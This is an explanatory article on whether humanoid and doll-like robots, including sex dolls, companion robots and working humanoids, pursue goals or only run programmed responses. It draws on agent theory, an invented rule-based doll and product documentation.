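# Do Humanoid and Doll-Like Robots Have Goals, or Only Programmed Responses?

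## The robots in question and what "goal" can mean

Humanoid robots are shaped like people, with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Doll-like robots have the same shape but move far less. Most are silicone or plastic figures with some electronics inside, and many are sold for sexual use. Both kinds make sounds when touched and answer questions aloud, and the more capable humanoids may fetch a cup from the table when told to. Whether any of these responses serves a goal of the machine depends on how the machine produces its outputs, and machines that look similar do this in quite different ways.

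Most humanoid and doll-like robots fall into three types. In a doll with sensors and motors, touch sensors under the skin send signals to a small controller, which plays a recording or runs a motor. A doll with a chatbot also has a microphone that picks up speech, a language program that composes a reply, and a speaker that plays it, sometimes with matching movements of the lips and eyes. The rest of its body may be no more active than in the first type. In a humanoid with a learned controller, a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numbers in training, not from rules that a person wrote) turns readings from cameras and joints into motor commands that make the robot walk or handle objects.

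Danaher (2017), in *Should We Be Thinking About Sex Robots?*, defines a sex robot as an artificial entity for sexual use that has a humanoid form, humanlike movement and some degree of artificial intelligence, which may be no more than preprogrammed responses. This definition covers both a figure that plays a handful of recordings and a hypothetical machine with human-level intelligence, so it doesn't settle whether a sex robot has goals.

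### Why two options are too few

"Goals or only programmed responses" mixes up two things. "Programmed" describes where a behaviour came from (a person wrote it), while "response" describes how it works (an input sets off an output, and nothing in the machine takes account of what the output will bring about). A behaviour can be one without the other. Programmers wrote the route-finding code in a satellite navigation unit by hand, yet that code compares where different roads lead. A phone keyboard's rules for guessing the next word came from training on a great deal of text, not from a programmer, yet they only turn the last few words into a guess. So whether a machine was programmed or trained is no argument for or against its having goals.

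There is also a lot of room between a doorbell and a person. Going up from the doorbell, the machinery that settles the next output gets richer roughly like this:

1. A stimulus-response rule is a fixed link from a sensed input to an output, with no reference to what the output brings about. Press a doorbell and it rings, whether or not anybody is home.
2. A rule with internal state adds a stored value, such as a counter or a mode, that changes how the machine answers the same input. A vending machine may do nothing on the first coin and release a drink on the third, because it keeps a running total.
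3. Feedback control measures the gap between the present value of something and a set value, and acts to reduce that gap. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room. Its output changes its own next reading.
4. A learned policy is a mapping from everything a system has sensed to what it does, where training produced the mapping. The phone keyboard has one.
5. Search over predicted outcomes works out what each available action would lead to and picks the action with the best result. The navigation unit estimates arrival times for several routes and recommends the quickest. Type in a new address and every turn changes, without anyone rewriting a rule.

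The learned policy doesn't fit well in this order, because every device on the list has a policy of some kind and "learned" only describes how the policy came about. Internally, a trained network might work like an enormous set of stimulus-response rules, regulate something as a thermostat does, or carry out something close to search, which is harder to show. This is the main reason humanoids are harder to judge than simple dolls. An engineer can read a doll's rules in its code, but nobody can tell how a trained network works just by reading its few billion numbers.

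### Russell and Norvig's classes

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig (2010) sort programs along similar lines, using an automated taxi as the running example. A simple reflex agent applies condition-action rules to its current input alone, such as braking when it detects brake lights ahead. A model-based reflex agent also keeps an internal state that represents what its sensors cannot currently detect, such as the position of a car behind a truck. It updates that state using knowledge of how the world changes and what its own actions do, but it still selects actions by rules.

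The real break comes with the goal-based agent. This design holds a description of desirable situations, for instance being at the passenger's destination, and works out which actions lead there. Suppose it starts to rain. A goal-based taxi updates one piece of knowledge, how well its brakes work, and all of its braking shifts to suit. The designer of a reflex taxi has to rewrite many rules. A utility-based agent goes further and replaces the yes-or-no goal with a score for each outcome, so that it can trade speed against safety. When it is unsure what will happen, it picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

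$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s),$$

where $s$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and $U(s)$ is the outcome's score.

Any of these designs can become a learning agent if it gains a part that alters its rules or knowledge, a critic that compares results with a fixed standard of performance, and a part that proposes exploratory actions. Russell and Norvig place the standard outside the agent because an agent that could edit the standard might change it to match whatever it already does.

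The chapter's most useful example for the question of goals, though, is a simplified vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its whole program is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Russell and Norvig award one point for every clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. Under that scoring, and given a few assumptions about the two squares, no other program has a higher expected score. Yet the program contains no score, no description of a clean floor and no prediction, so a machine can serve a purpose as well as possible without representing it. Such a program is brittle, however. Without its location sensor, a cleaner that follows a fixed rule for clean squares will keep moving against the same wall forever if it starts on the wrong side.

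### What counts as an agent, and where the thermostat falls

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They point out that even a pocket calculator fits, since one could describe it as choosing to display 4 after someone enters 2 + 2, but that this description would not help anyone understand calculators. They intend the term as a tool for analysis. A thermostat easily meets the definition, and *Intelligent Agents* (2010), a set of course slides on their book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots.

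A basic thermostat has the structure of a simple reflex agent, since it turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. This puts it in the lowest of Russell and Norvig's classes, although it is two steps above the doorbell on the list of devices. The two rankings are compatible because Russell and Norvig's classes describe the program, whereas feedback involves the program, the heater and the room together. The thermostat's rule is about as simple as the doorbell's, but the feedback loop through the room holds the temperature.

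Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a narrower definition to separate agents from ordinary software. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses and changes that environment over time, pursues "its own agenda", and acts to influence what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A spell checker that the writer starts by hand typically fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects words as they appear might qualify. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat and a bacterium both qualify, and they concede that the class is probably too large to be useful without further conditions.

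An agent can have "its own agenda" even if another agent designed that agenda into it. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, traces the agenda to built-in drives. A thermostat has exactly one, which is hardwired, to keep the temperature within a range. On his view the thermostat acts, while a hammer is only an instrument of the carpenter who uses it, as a payroll program is of whoever runs it. The difference seems to be that the thermostat keeps correcting the temperature without anyone operating it.

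Franklin and Graesser list "goal-oriented" among four properties that every agent has, and they define it as not simply acting in response to the environment. It is hard to see how a thermostat meets that definition, since switching on when the air gets cold looks like a plain case of responding. They also treat flexibility, meaning that an agent's actions are not scripted, as optional, so a machine could pass their test with every action scripted.

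Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, uses a stricter definition. An agent must have lasting and measurable effects on its environment, pursue adaptable goals through plans of several steps, and keep some representation of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. Simple chatbots and purely reactive systems do not qualify. A robot vacuum cleaner does, with the lowest grade for goal-directed behaviour. A plain thermostat, which has one fixed target and no plan, would presumably not qualify. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no widely accepted definition. Because a thermostat is an agent on one respectable account and probably not on another, deciding whether a doll is an agent would settle very little, and it is better to ask about goals directly.

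### Minimal goals, goal-directed control and designers' goals

The weakest useful sense of "goal" is the minimal goal, a state that a system tends to reach or keep from many starting points and despite disturbance. The idea comes from *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), which calls any such system an optimizing system. This sense is weak enough to include a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from wherever someone places it and does so again after a push.

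Flint deals with the ball by grading such systems. One measure is how many kinds of disturbance a system withstands. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, whereas a capable robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Another measure is how small a change would give the system a different target. Changing a few values in memory will make the robot take the ball somewhere else, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a new spot by itself. A thermostat does poorly on the first measure, because it can't keep a room warm with a window open in January, but well on the second, because a turn of the dial gives it a new target.

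Goal-directed control is more demanding, because the system must choose an action based on the action's outcome and how much that outcome is worth. The thermostat does not do this, since its rule would switch the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to blow cold air. A navigation unit does choose routes this way, and Russell and Norvig's goal-based and utility-based agents are general designs for doing so.

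Finally, a designer's goal belongs to the people who built or use the machine, and the machine serves it. An alarm clock serves the goal of getting somebody up. If the sleeper stays in bed, a basic clock does nothing more, so getting somebody up is not even a minimal goal of the clock. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents Situated in Environments*, observe that an agent's preferences are often its designer's preferences, though an agent can sometimes acquire goals while it runs. They describe the thermostat as having embedded preferences that it arguably does not know. This description suits engineering, but it leaves open whether "keep the room pleasant" is the thermostat's goal or only the householder's. Philosophers who think feedback is the basis of purpose answer that question differently from those who think purpose requires more.

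A doll maker may want users to feel desired and may design every output for that purpose. This shows only that the maker has a goal.

### Autonomy and consciousness

"Autonomous" also has a range of meanings. In engineering it usually refers to operational autonomy, meaning that a system does a task from sensing and internal state without a person intervening. Poole and Mackworth use the word similarly, calling a system semi-autonomous when a human stays in the loop. A thermostat has operational autonomy over its one task, while a humanoid that a hidden operator controls remotely has almost none, however lifelike it looks.

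Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" differently: an agent lacks it to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts. Their example is a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If the ball is removed on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. The beetle has full operational autonomy because no one steers it, but it relies on an assumption built in by evolution, that the ball will still be there, and does not check.

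Personal autonomy means governing oneself by ends or reasons that are one's own, which requires much more than operating without human intervention or being able to learn. People mean this kind of autonomy when they ask whether a robot could really consent or refuse. A company that advertises an autonomous companion may truthfully mean that the robot operates without human intervention, but a buyer may think the company is claiming that the robot has a self.

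Whether a robot is conscious is a separate question from whether it has goals. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but hardly anyone thinks it feels the cold. A person half asleep in the sun has experiences and may not be pursuing any goal. Danaher brings up machine consciousness when he asks whether a robot without an inner life could return affection. Findings about how a robot selects its actions would not answer that question by themselves.

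### An example doll with three rules

An invented doll, simpler than most products, makes these distinctions easier to apply. It has three touch sites and three recordings, and touching a given site always plays the same recording.

| Touch site | Output |
|---|---|
| Hand | "Hello." |
| Shoulder | "That feels nice." |
| Breast | "Don't stop." |

This is the entire program. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the doll is a simple reflex agent, and the table contains only stimulus-response rules. The doll does nothing if the user stops touching it, although "Don't stop" is worded as a request for more touch and a listener could easily take it as a sign that the doll wants something. Franklin and Graesser's test gives a less clear result. The recording may well prompt the user to touch the doll again, in which case the output does affect what the doll senses later. But this doesn't show that the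 doll speaks *in order to* bring that about, since the table would be the same if "Don't stop" made every user stop.

The programmer now adds a counter, $A$, and names it "arousal". It starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 10. Each touch adds 1, and every ten seconds without a touch subtracts 1. After each touch, the doll updates $A$ and then looks up its output in a wider table.

| Touch site | Output while $A$ is below 5 | Output when $A$ is 5 or more |
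|---|---|---|
| Hand | "Hello." | "Don't stop." |
| Shoulder | "That feels nice." | "Don't stop." |
| Breast | "Don't stop." | "Don't stop." |

Someone who touches the hand five times in quick succession hears "Hello" four times and then "Don't stop". If the same person then waits twenty seconds, $A$ drops to 3, so the next touch raises it to 4 and the doll says "Hello" again.

With the counter, the same touch has different results at different times, so a person who does not know about $A$ can no longer predict the doll's response from the touch alone, and may begin to speak of its mood. The doll's behaviour now depends, in principle, on its history. There are four possible readings at any moment (no touch, or a touch at one of the three sites), so a table with a separate row for every history of up to ten readings would have 1,398,100 rows. The program needs only six entries and one stored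 number, because that number holds everything about the past that the doll uses.

The counter does not give the doll anything to aim at. No line of the program compares $A$ with a target value, and no output depends on whether it would raise or lower $A$. Renaming the variable "recent touches" would not change the doll's behavior. After a disturbance, the counter drifts back only to zero, much as the ball drifts to the bottom of the valley. Read literally, the definition might count zero as a minimal goal, but the doll's speech does not help it get there, and "Don't stop" suggests the opposite goal.

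A small addition would make a larger difference than the counter did. If the doll called out whenever $A$ fell below 3 and kept calling until touches raised $A$ again, it would be measuring the gap between $A$ and 3 and acting to close it, with the user filling the heater's role. But it would still keep calling in an empty house, because it would have no way to predict whether calling works.

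## What dolls with sensors, motors and chatbots do

The invented doll is easy to judge because its whole program fits in a small table. Makers of real dolls don't publish their programs, so the evidence comes from manuals, help pages, shop listings and interviews with company heads. These sources vary a lot in quality. An owner would soon notice if the words a manual lists for moving a leg did nothing, but there is much less to check a founder's description against when nobody outside the company has used the robot.

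### Roxxxy, Samantha and Harmony

Douglas Hines, the founder of TrueCompanion, showed a talking sex doll named Roxxxy in 2010. According to 三伏 (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *第一批性爱机器人，满足了谁？*, it could not walk or move its limbs by itself, and a speaker under its wig played recorded speech. *A New Breed of Sex Robots and Sex Dolls*, a chapter of a book on artificial women, also describes the demonstrations. Voice actors had recorded the lines, and speech-recognition software matched them to what the user said. When asked "How was your day?", Roxxxy said it had been great and asked the same question back. When touched, it might say "So exciting!" Hines also offered preset characters, such as the reserved Frigid Farrah and the outgoing Wild Wendy.

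Roxxxy was also supposed to say it shared its user's tastes. If he liked Porsches, the doll would say it did too. The program only has to store his answer and later play a matching line to make this sound like the start of a relationship. Roxxxy never went into production, so all of this describes a prototype shown in its inventor's own videos.

The Spanish engineer Sergi Santos relied more on internal state in his doll Samantha. Input from touch sensors could change the doll's internal mode, so its response to a touch could depend on earlier touches. The invented doll's counter is a cruder version of this mechanism.

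RealDoll, a Californian maker of silicone dolls, introduced Harmony, a motorised head and neck for an otherwise ordinary doll, in 2018. RealDoll X's *How can we help you?*, the help page for a later version, explains that the eyes move and blink, the mouth moves in time with speech, and the head tilts and turns. An app on the owner's phone controls all of these movements. The company also offered a Bluetooth speaker that fits inside the head of a doll without motors, and it confirmed that owners could put the speaker in another object instead. The app would hold the same conversation through any object containing the speaker.

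Owners gave Harmony a personality by dividing points among traits such as "affectionate", "talkative" and "jealous". According to *A New Breed of Sex Robots and Sex Dolls*, Matt McMullen, the company's founder, said that an owner could set talkativeness or interest in sex to zero. Harmony's jealousy was therefore a number its owner had chosen, which presumably made some replies more likely than others.

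People also wrote many of the replies, since RealDoll X mentions thousands of lines of content from its staff. But by 2019 the system also used GPT, a language model from OpenAI, as co-developer Kino Coursey explained at a workshop described in *Androids for Different Areas of Application*. A language model is a neural network that continues a text, so it can produce sentences that nobody at the company wrote. Harmony's developers were then moving towards such replies from an older method that matched patterns in the user's words to prepared answers.

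This mixture matters for remarks that sound like evidence of a goal. When McMullen asked Harmony whether it wanted to walk, it answered that it wanted nothing but him, and when he asked about its dreams, it said its main goal was to be a good companion, 三伏 reports. A writer may have typed those lines, or a language model may have composed them. Either way, they don't show that the program held such a goal and used it to choose what to do. The documented parts of the app are dialogue, trait settings, a memory of the user's tastes and control of the face.

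The evidence on touch is less clear. Drawing on company websites, the Foundation for Responsible Robotics (2017) reported that the sex robots of the time, including Harmony, had sensors all over the body. But RealDoll X says on its own help page that the dolls will have touch sensors "soon". A maker's admission that a feature is missing is better evidence than a summary of advertising, so Harmony probably did not respond to touch as the report implies, at least when the company wrote that page.

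### What companies sell, test and advertise in late 2026

Some new dolls have no electronics. A range of male dolls that RealDoll began selling in November 2026 has no speech, app connection or vibration, according to *RealDoll's Logan* (Fullerton, 2026), an article on a trade website.

Among the dolls with motors, the legs from the Chinese maker Evas Doll have the clearest documentation. Fullerton (2026), in *Evas Doll Gives Its Sex Dolls Voice-Controlled Robot Legs*, summarizes the retailer's instructions. The owner says the wake word "Xiaoyi" and then one command from a fixed list, such as "lift left leg". Four motors at the hips and two at the knees can lift, straighten or spread the legs, and a control box gives spoken feedback. The command "That's enough" stops the movement and slowly lowers both legs. The owner has to leave about three seconds between commands and wake the system again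 after a minute without use. The legs run on mains power through a cable, and their joints go limp when the power is off. Evas Doll offers the motors on two sizes of doll, and even the retailer doesn't call the motorized doll a complete sex robot. As documented, the system follows a short list of stimulus-response rules and stores only whether it is awake.

WMDoll, another Chinese company, has focused on conversation. In 2021 it tried building a smart speaker chip into a doll, and the result worked about as well as a smart speaker, according to 余 (2026) in *中国AI情趣娃娃，成了全球抢手货*. In late 2024 it began connecting dolls to language models such as ChatGPT and Llama, and its MetaBox series followed in 2025 with a choice of eight personalities. The doll costs $1,500 to $2,000, and conversation costs extra. 余 puts the fee at $100 to $200 a month, while 三伏 describes a $100 activation charge followed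 by subscriptions. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that the doll loses its memory if the owner stops paying, so it evidently can't retain remembered details without the paid service.

RealDoll's new generation of robots is still in testing. *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (Fullerton, 2026) reports that twelve owners had the first versions in October 2026 and that the company expected a price of $21,000 to $24,000. The robot moves much as Harmony does, turning its head, blinking, and moving its lips during speech. Its head has no cameras yet, but the company is developing them. The main change is that the robot shares its memory with an avatar in an app, so a conversation can begin on the phone and continue with the doll. Owners will also be able to load a chatbot personality they already use elsewhere. Some versions will give spoken lessons about consent.

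Realbotix, RealDoll's sister company, makes humanoids for receptions and trade shows as well as for companionship. Its newest are four armless tabletop models, which were on pre-order for under $12,000 in November (Thompson, 2026, *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*).

Much of what UBTech claims about its U1 series is hard to check, although the robots have been shown in public. UBTech, a large Chinese robot maker, launched the series on 30 June 2026 as emotional companions and explicitly not as sexual partners. 三伏 gives prices from 119,800 yuan for a half-body version to 990,000 yuan for the most mobile male model. UBTech claims that the robots recognise more than 20 subtle emotions and perform 90 per cent of basic human movements. People who tried one saw its mouth move and its head turn slightly towards whoever was speaking, and they could bend its fingers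 into different positions by hand. Several of the most expensive models walked past at the launch, but the female robot's movements were jerky. The battery lasts two to four hours. Even if the emotion recognition works, it only gives the program a label such as "sad", and another part of the program determines what the robot does with that label.

Somnia Lab, a Hong Kong startup with engineers in Shenzhen, advertises the most ambitious body, the Model L. The company develops the robot's movements by filming people in motion-capture suits, which record how they move. The robot will not walk. Fullerton (2026), in *Somnia Lab Sex Robot Model L*, found more than 100 "sexual interactions" on the product page but only four positions on the cheapest version, with more to come through updates. The founder, who goes by Xara, cited 165 movements to a Hong Kong outlet. In September the pre-order button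 did not work, most of the pictures looked like computer renderings, and the company planned to ship in 2027. By late November Somnia Lab was taking reservations at an estimated $15,999 to $43,999 (Iglesias, 2026, *Model L*), but that does not show that the finished robot does what the website describes.

### From a touch to a sound

When someone presses a sensor in a doll's hip, the pressure changes an electrical signal. A small controller detects the touch using only fixed rules. It reads the signal many times a second, compares it with a threshold, and registers something like "hip, pressed" when the signal passes that threshold. The threshold keeps a fold in the bedclothes from counting as a touch.

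The program may then check stored values. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics notes that a robot's response to touch sometimes depends on the personality the owner has chosen. A doll set to "Frigid Farrah" could therefore respond to a press on the hip differently from the same doll set to "Wild Wendy". The program finds the entry for that place and personality, and the speaker plays the recording. Makers describe the sensors and the sounds but not the processing between them, so the steps given here are based on how such devices are usually built.

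In a newer doll, the controller could turn the press into words, such as "the user has touched your hip", and add them to the language model's conversation. The replies would then vary, and nobody would have to write them in advance. The link from the sensor to the language model would still be fixed, though an observer who heard the varied replies might conclude that the doll had stopped following rules.

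Somnia Lab's published details don't show which method Model L will use. Every version will have touch sensors on the breasts, hips and vagina, but the only effect of a tap that Fullerton reports is turning on a "sleep companion" mode, which a spoken word can also turn on. RealDoll evidently stores some data about touch too, because its president, Sue Ennis, told Fullerton that the company could read how many times a user had a physical interaction. This resembles the invented doll's counter, except that Ennis didn't say the number affects what the robot does.

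### From a sentence to a reply

The manual for KOIBOT, a talking silicone doll, gives more detail about how the doll handles speech than about how it handles touch. One of its examples is "Remember, I don't like celery." An owner might tell the doll this on Monday and ask it on Friday what to cook.

| What happens | What kind of part does it |
|---|---|
| The program checks whether the doll is resting; if so, only its name or the wake word has any effect | Stored value and rule |
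| A speech recogniser turns the sound into text | Trained network, separate from the language model |
| The word "Remember" marks the sentence as something to save | Rule, or possibly the language model |
| The program adds the dislike of celery to a list | Stored value |
| On Friday, the program copies the saved line into the text that the language model receives, along with the question | Rule |
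| The language model writes a suggestion without celery | Language model |
| A speech synthesiser turns the words into sound, and the face moves to match | Separate programs |

The KOIBOT manual describes the commands, the rest mode and the saved list, which owners can read and correct in the app. It doesn't name a language model, but it would be hard to offer open conversation without one. The remaining steps are typical of chatbots with a memory.

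On Friday the doll may seem to have considered its owner's feelings. Its language model did work out which dishes contain celery, which a recording could not do. But it could avoid those dishes only because another part of the program had included the relevant sentence in its input. If the owner deletes that entry, the doll may well suggest celery soup next time.

Some of the doll's most personal lines need no language model. When setup succeeds, the owner hears "Hi, I am Rola. Thank you for bringing me to life." The manual prints these words, so they are almost certainly fixed. Without a network connection, the doll may instead ask its "Master" to check the connection. That line has to work when the doll can't reach any program on the internet, which suggests that it is stored in the head.

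The rest mode is internal state, like the invented doll's counter. A visitor who hadn't heard the command "Be quiet" might think the doll was sulking.

### Whether the language model moves the body

A doll that talks about wanting to hold someone's hand may have no motors in its arms. Fullerton describes RealDoll's new robots as essentially sex dolls with robotic heads, so their arms have no motors, and even a sophisticated language model can't make them reach for anything.

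Even when a robot's face moves as it talks, the language model may control only the words. Realbotix explains in an FAQ from about 2025 that its robots converse only in English because Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, did not offer lip movements for other languages. The lip movements therefore depend on a speech service, not on the model that composes the replies. Owners can replace Realbotix's language model with ChatGPT or a model running on their own computer. An ordinary chatbot has not been trained to work the motors in a Realbotix face, so other software must do it. The robots have no microphones, so the owner's phone or tablet picks up speech.

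A language model could have more influence by choosing gestures from a menu. Realbotix lists 14 body gestures for its full-size robot, including a wave, a hair flick, clapping and "Thinking". If the model wrote the label "wave" next to its reply, the app could play the wave. This would be easy to build, and KOIBOT may use something similar to make the funny face it promises an owner who feels down. Realbotix says its app coordinates all movement and dialogue, but doesn't explain whether the language model picks the gestures, the app picks them by rule, or the owner presses a button. Even with a menu, the model could not invent a movement or correct one halfway through. The "Thinking" gesture is also just an animation and doesn't show what the software is doing.

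Evas Doll's legs seem to bypass the language model altogether. A fixed phrase triggers a fixed movement, and no conversation needs to take place.

Somnia Lab claims much closer control. In June 2026, Xara told a Chinese technology reporter that a new AI model would adjust the robot's body in response to the user's voice and movements, starting from more than 160 basic positions. It would move the body slightly higher or lower to suit the user, as well as switching between positions (张, 2026, *第一批把性爱交给AI的人，出现了*). If this works, it is feedback control, which would make Model L different in kind from a doll that plays recordings. But when 张 visited, the first unit was in the next room and still needed adjustment.

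The motion-capture work doesn't settle the matter, because Somnia Lab could use the recordings in two ways. It could play them back, and the robot would then repeat the performer's movements even if the user had left the bed. Or it could use them to train a controller that responds to the robot's sensors. A short video of a smooth movement would look the same either way.

The dolls contain some feedback control. The listed parts of RealDoll X's robotic head include servos, which are motors that measure their own angle and correct it until it matches a command. If someone nudges the head to one side, the servo pushes it back. This fits the definition of a minimal goal better than anything documented about the doll's speech, although it works only against a small range of disturbances. Realbotix's motors, for instance, shut down after a hard collision. Model L's heating, which should keep parts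 of the body between 30 and 37 degrees, presumably works like a thermostat. These machines are therefore best equipped to maintain neck angle and body temperature, which have little to do with the affection or desire that their voices express.

### Closed code and the word "learns"

Realbotix declines to say which language models it builds its own on, or how it adapts them. Without the code, an outsider can't tell whether a reply was a prepared line or came from a language model, or whether the model triggered a gesture or the timing was a coincidence. Product descriptions can therefore rule out some abilities, since a doll without arm motors can't reach, but they explain little about how the parts a doll does have work together.

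The weakest evidence is the claim that a doll "learns". Realbotix says in its FAQ that its AI can learn from an owner's likes and dislikes through a memory system, and that owners can upload, edit and organise the memories themselves. Such a memory is a setting saved as a sentence, and the language model that uses it may never change. The company also calls its AI "generative", which it takes to mean that the AI continuously refines its responses. The technical term normally means only that a program produces new text.

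RealDoll X promises that the dialogue will improve as more people use the app, but that could mean only that its staff study conversations and write a better version for everyone. KOIBOT's "passive learning" goes a little further, because the program infers an owner's habits from ordinary talk without a command to remember them. But it stores what it infers in the same list that the owner can correct, so these habits too could be stored values.

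If a doll tried out various replies, recorded which ones kept its owner talking, and changed its later behaviour to get more of that result, the effects of its replies would shape what it did. Saving a dislike of celery doesn't involve this kind of feedback. None of these companies describes such a system, but one of them could still have it, since a company could do the training on its own computers and owners would notice only that they found it harder to stop talking to the doll.

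The answer for one doll may also change over time. Realbotix updates its robots' software over the internet, and its customers can connect a different language model whenever they like. Two robots with identical bodies may therefore run quite different programs, and either could be running a new one next month.

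## What controls a walking, working humanoid

Unlike the dolls, a humanoid has motors in its arms and legs, and something has to set the positions of dozens of joints many times a second. Makers do this in four ways. The robot can play back a motion that somebody prepared in advance. It can run a walking policy that a network learned by trial and error in a simulator. It can run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Or a person can control it from a distance, which is called teleoperation. One robot may combine several of these methods. For example, its legs may move by themselves, under a learned policy that keeps it on its feet, while a remote worker guides its arms.

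### Dancing and staying upright

In the simplest kind of playback, an engineer prepares a file that lists the angle of every joint at every moment, and the motors follow it. The start of the music is the input and the whole dance is the output. Figure, a Californian robot maker, puts most jumping, dancing and yoga by humanoids in this group in *Introducing Helix 02*, its early 2026 announcement of a control system. It says these systems replay motions planned offline, and the behaviour collapses if an object shifts. Figure competes with the companies that build the dancing robots, so it has a reason to criticise them. But a dance show needs little more than playback, since the stage is flat and nobody moves the props.

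Most humanoids also seem to be meant for performing. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) repeats an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Zhou put the number doing work in the low thousands and said that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. This is one executive's guess, but even if it is off by a factor of two, more humanoids are used for entertainment than for work.

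A two-legged robot that only played back a file of joint angles would soon fall, because motors never follow a file exactly and floors are never perfectly even. So a show that looks like pure playback usually combines a file, which sets the posture for each moment, with a balance policy, which computes how to reach that posture without falling.

Engineers now mostly produce such policies by reinforcement learning in simulation. They build a physics model of the robot and let a network control it. At first the commands are close to random and the simulated robot falls over at once. After each step the simulator computes a reward, and the training program adjusts the network so that commands which led to more reward become more likely. Figure's balance network, System 0, learned by copying human movement. The company converted more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion to the robot's joints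 and ran over 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. The announcement gives no formula for the reward, but a common choice for this kind of training is

$$r_t = \exp\left(-k\,\lVert q_t - q_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\right),$$

where $q_t$ lists the robot's joint angles at time $t$, $q_t^{\text{ref}}$ lists those of the recorded person, and $k$ determines how strict the comparison is. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the robot drifts away from it.

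Figure also varied the simulated conditions widely. In such training, engineers typically change the friction of the floor, the weight of the limbs and the strength of the motors, so that the real robot falls within the range of conditions the network has trained on. The finished network has 10 million adjustable numbers and sends motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure says the network replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

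Staying upright is a good candidate for a minimal goal. A robot with a policy like this can recover from many starting postures and, within limits, from pushes, by shifting its weight or taking a step. But the simulator that calculated the reward during training is not on the robot. The network computes motor commands from joint readings and, as far as anyone has described, does not calculate the reward. It resembles Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, whose actions scored well under a rule that was not in its program.

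### Learning to handle objects from demonstrations

Handling objects is harder to learn in simulation, partly because cloth, liquids and cluttered drawers are hard to simulate. Most vision-language-action models therefore learn mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. A network then learns to produce those commands from the images.

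Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, write this down for the latest model from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops control software for many kinds of robot. Training adjusts the network's numbers, $\theta$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of recordings, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the cameras and joint sensors have recently registered, $C_t$ is the instruction and any other context, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the short run of actions that came next in the recording. Training makes the recorded actions more probable, but the formula has no term for whether the cup ended up in the sink. A good imitator would learn to do whatever the demonstrators always did, whether that was putting the cup in the sink or missing by an inch.

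The recordings are expensive because someone has to steer the robot throughout. Figure's first Helix model, from 2025, learned from about 500 hours of teleoperated movement, according to Alex Knowledge Base's *Helix*, a summary of the company's report. Figure has since turned to recordings of people, which are much cheaper to collect. Its newest model, Helix 2.5, started from random numbers and trained first on Index, Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour. It then trained on robot data for tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

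In September 2026 Figure published a test of Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes where it had collected no data. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind and that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A model with the same task data but no Index training succeeded in 9% of trials, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, a partly finished job scored nothing, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The same article notes that the homes and objects were new to the model, but it had already practised all three chores elsewhere.

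This is still the company's own test, but it is much more informative than a video of one success. Averaged over the three chores, the robot reached the intended state from an unfamiliar starting point 56% of the time. That is some evidence for a minimal goal, though the same success rate would be unacceptable in a thermostat.

### "Put the cup in the sink"

Many humanoids use two models, one to make a plan and one to turn the plan into movement commands, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. Figure's Helix 02 has this structure with the balance network added underneath. If a user asks it to put the cup in the sink, the instruction passes through the layers roughly like this:

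1. The slow model, System 2, receives the sentence as text, together with images from the robot's cameras. It is a vision-language model, so it can connect the word "cup" with an object in the picture.
2. System 2 puts out a list of numbers that stands for something like "walk to the table and pick up the cup". People can't read such a list directly. The slow model in the first Helix had 7 billion adjustable numbers and produced a new list seven to nine times a second.
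3. The fast model, System 1, receives that list along with readings from the head cameras, the palm cameras, the fingertips and the joints. It puts out a target position for every joint in the body 200 times a second.
4. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced as its arm stretches out.
5. With the cup in the hand, the camera images look different, so System 2 produces a different list, this time for carrying the cup to the sink. The faster layers follow it in the same way.

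Figure doesn't say how often System 2, the slow model in Helix 02, runs. If it still runs about eight times a second, each list it produces is used for 25 outputs of System 1 and 125 of System 0. When a cup starts to slip, the fingertip readings can therefore change, and then the grip, before System 2 produces a new list. Figure writes that System 2 "reasons slowly about goals", but much of what looks like determination in such a robot, such as catching hold of a sliding cup, probably comes from Systems 1 and 0.

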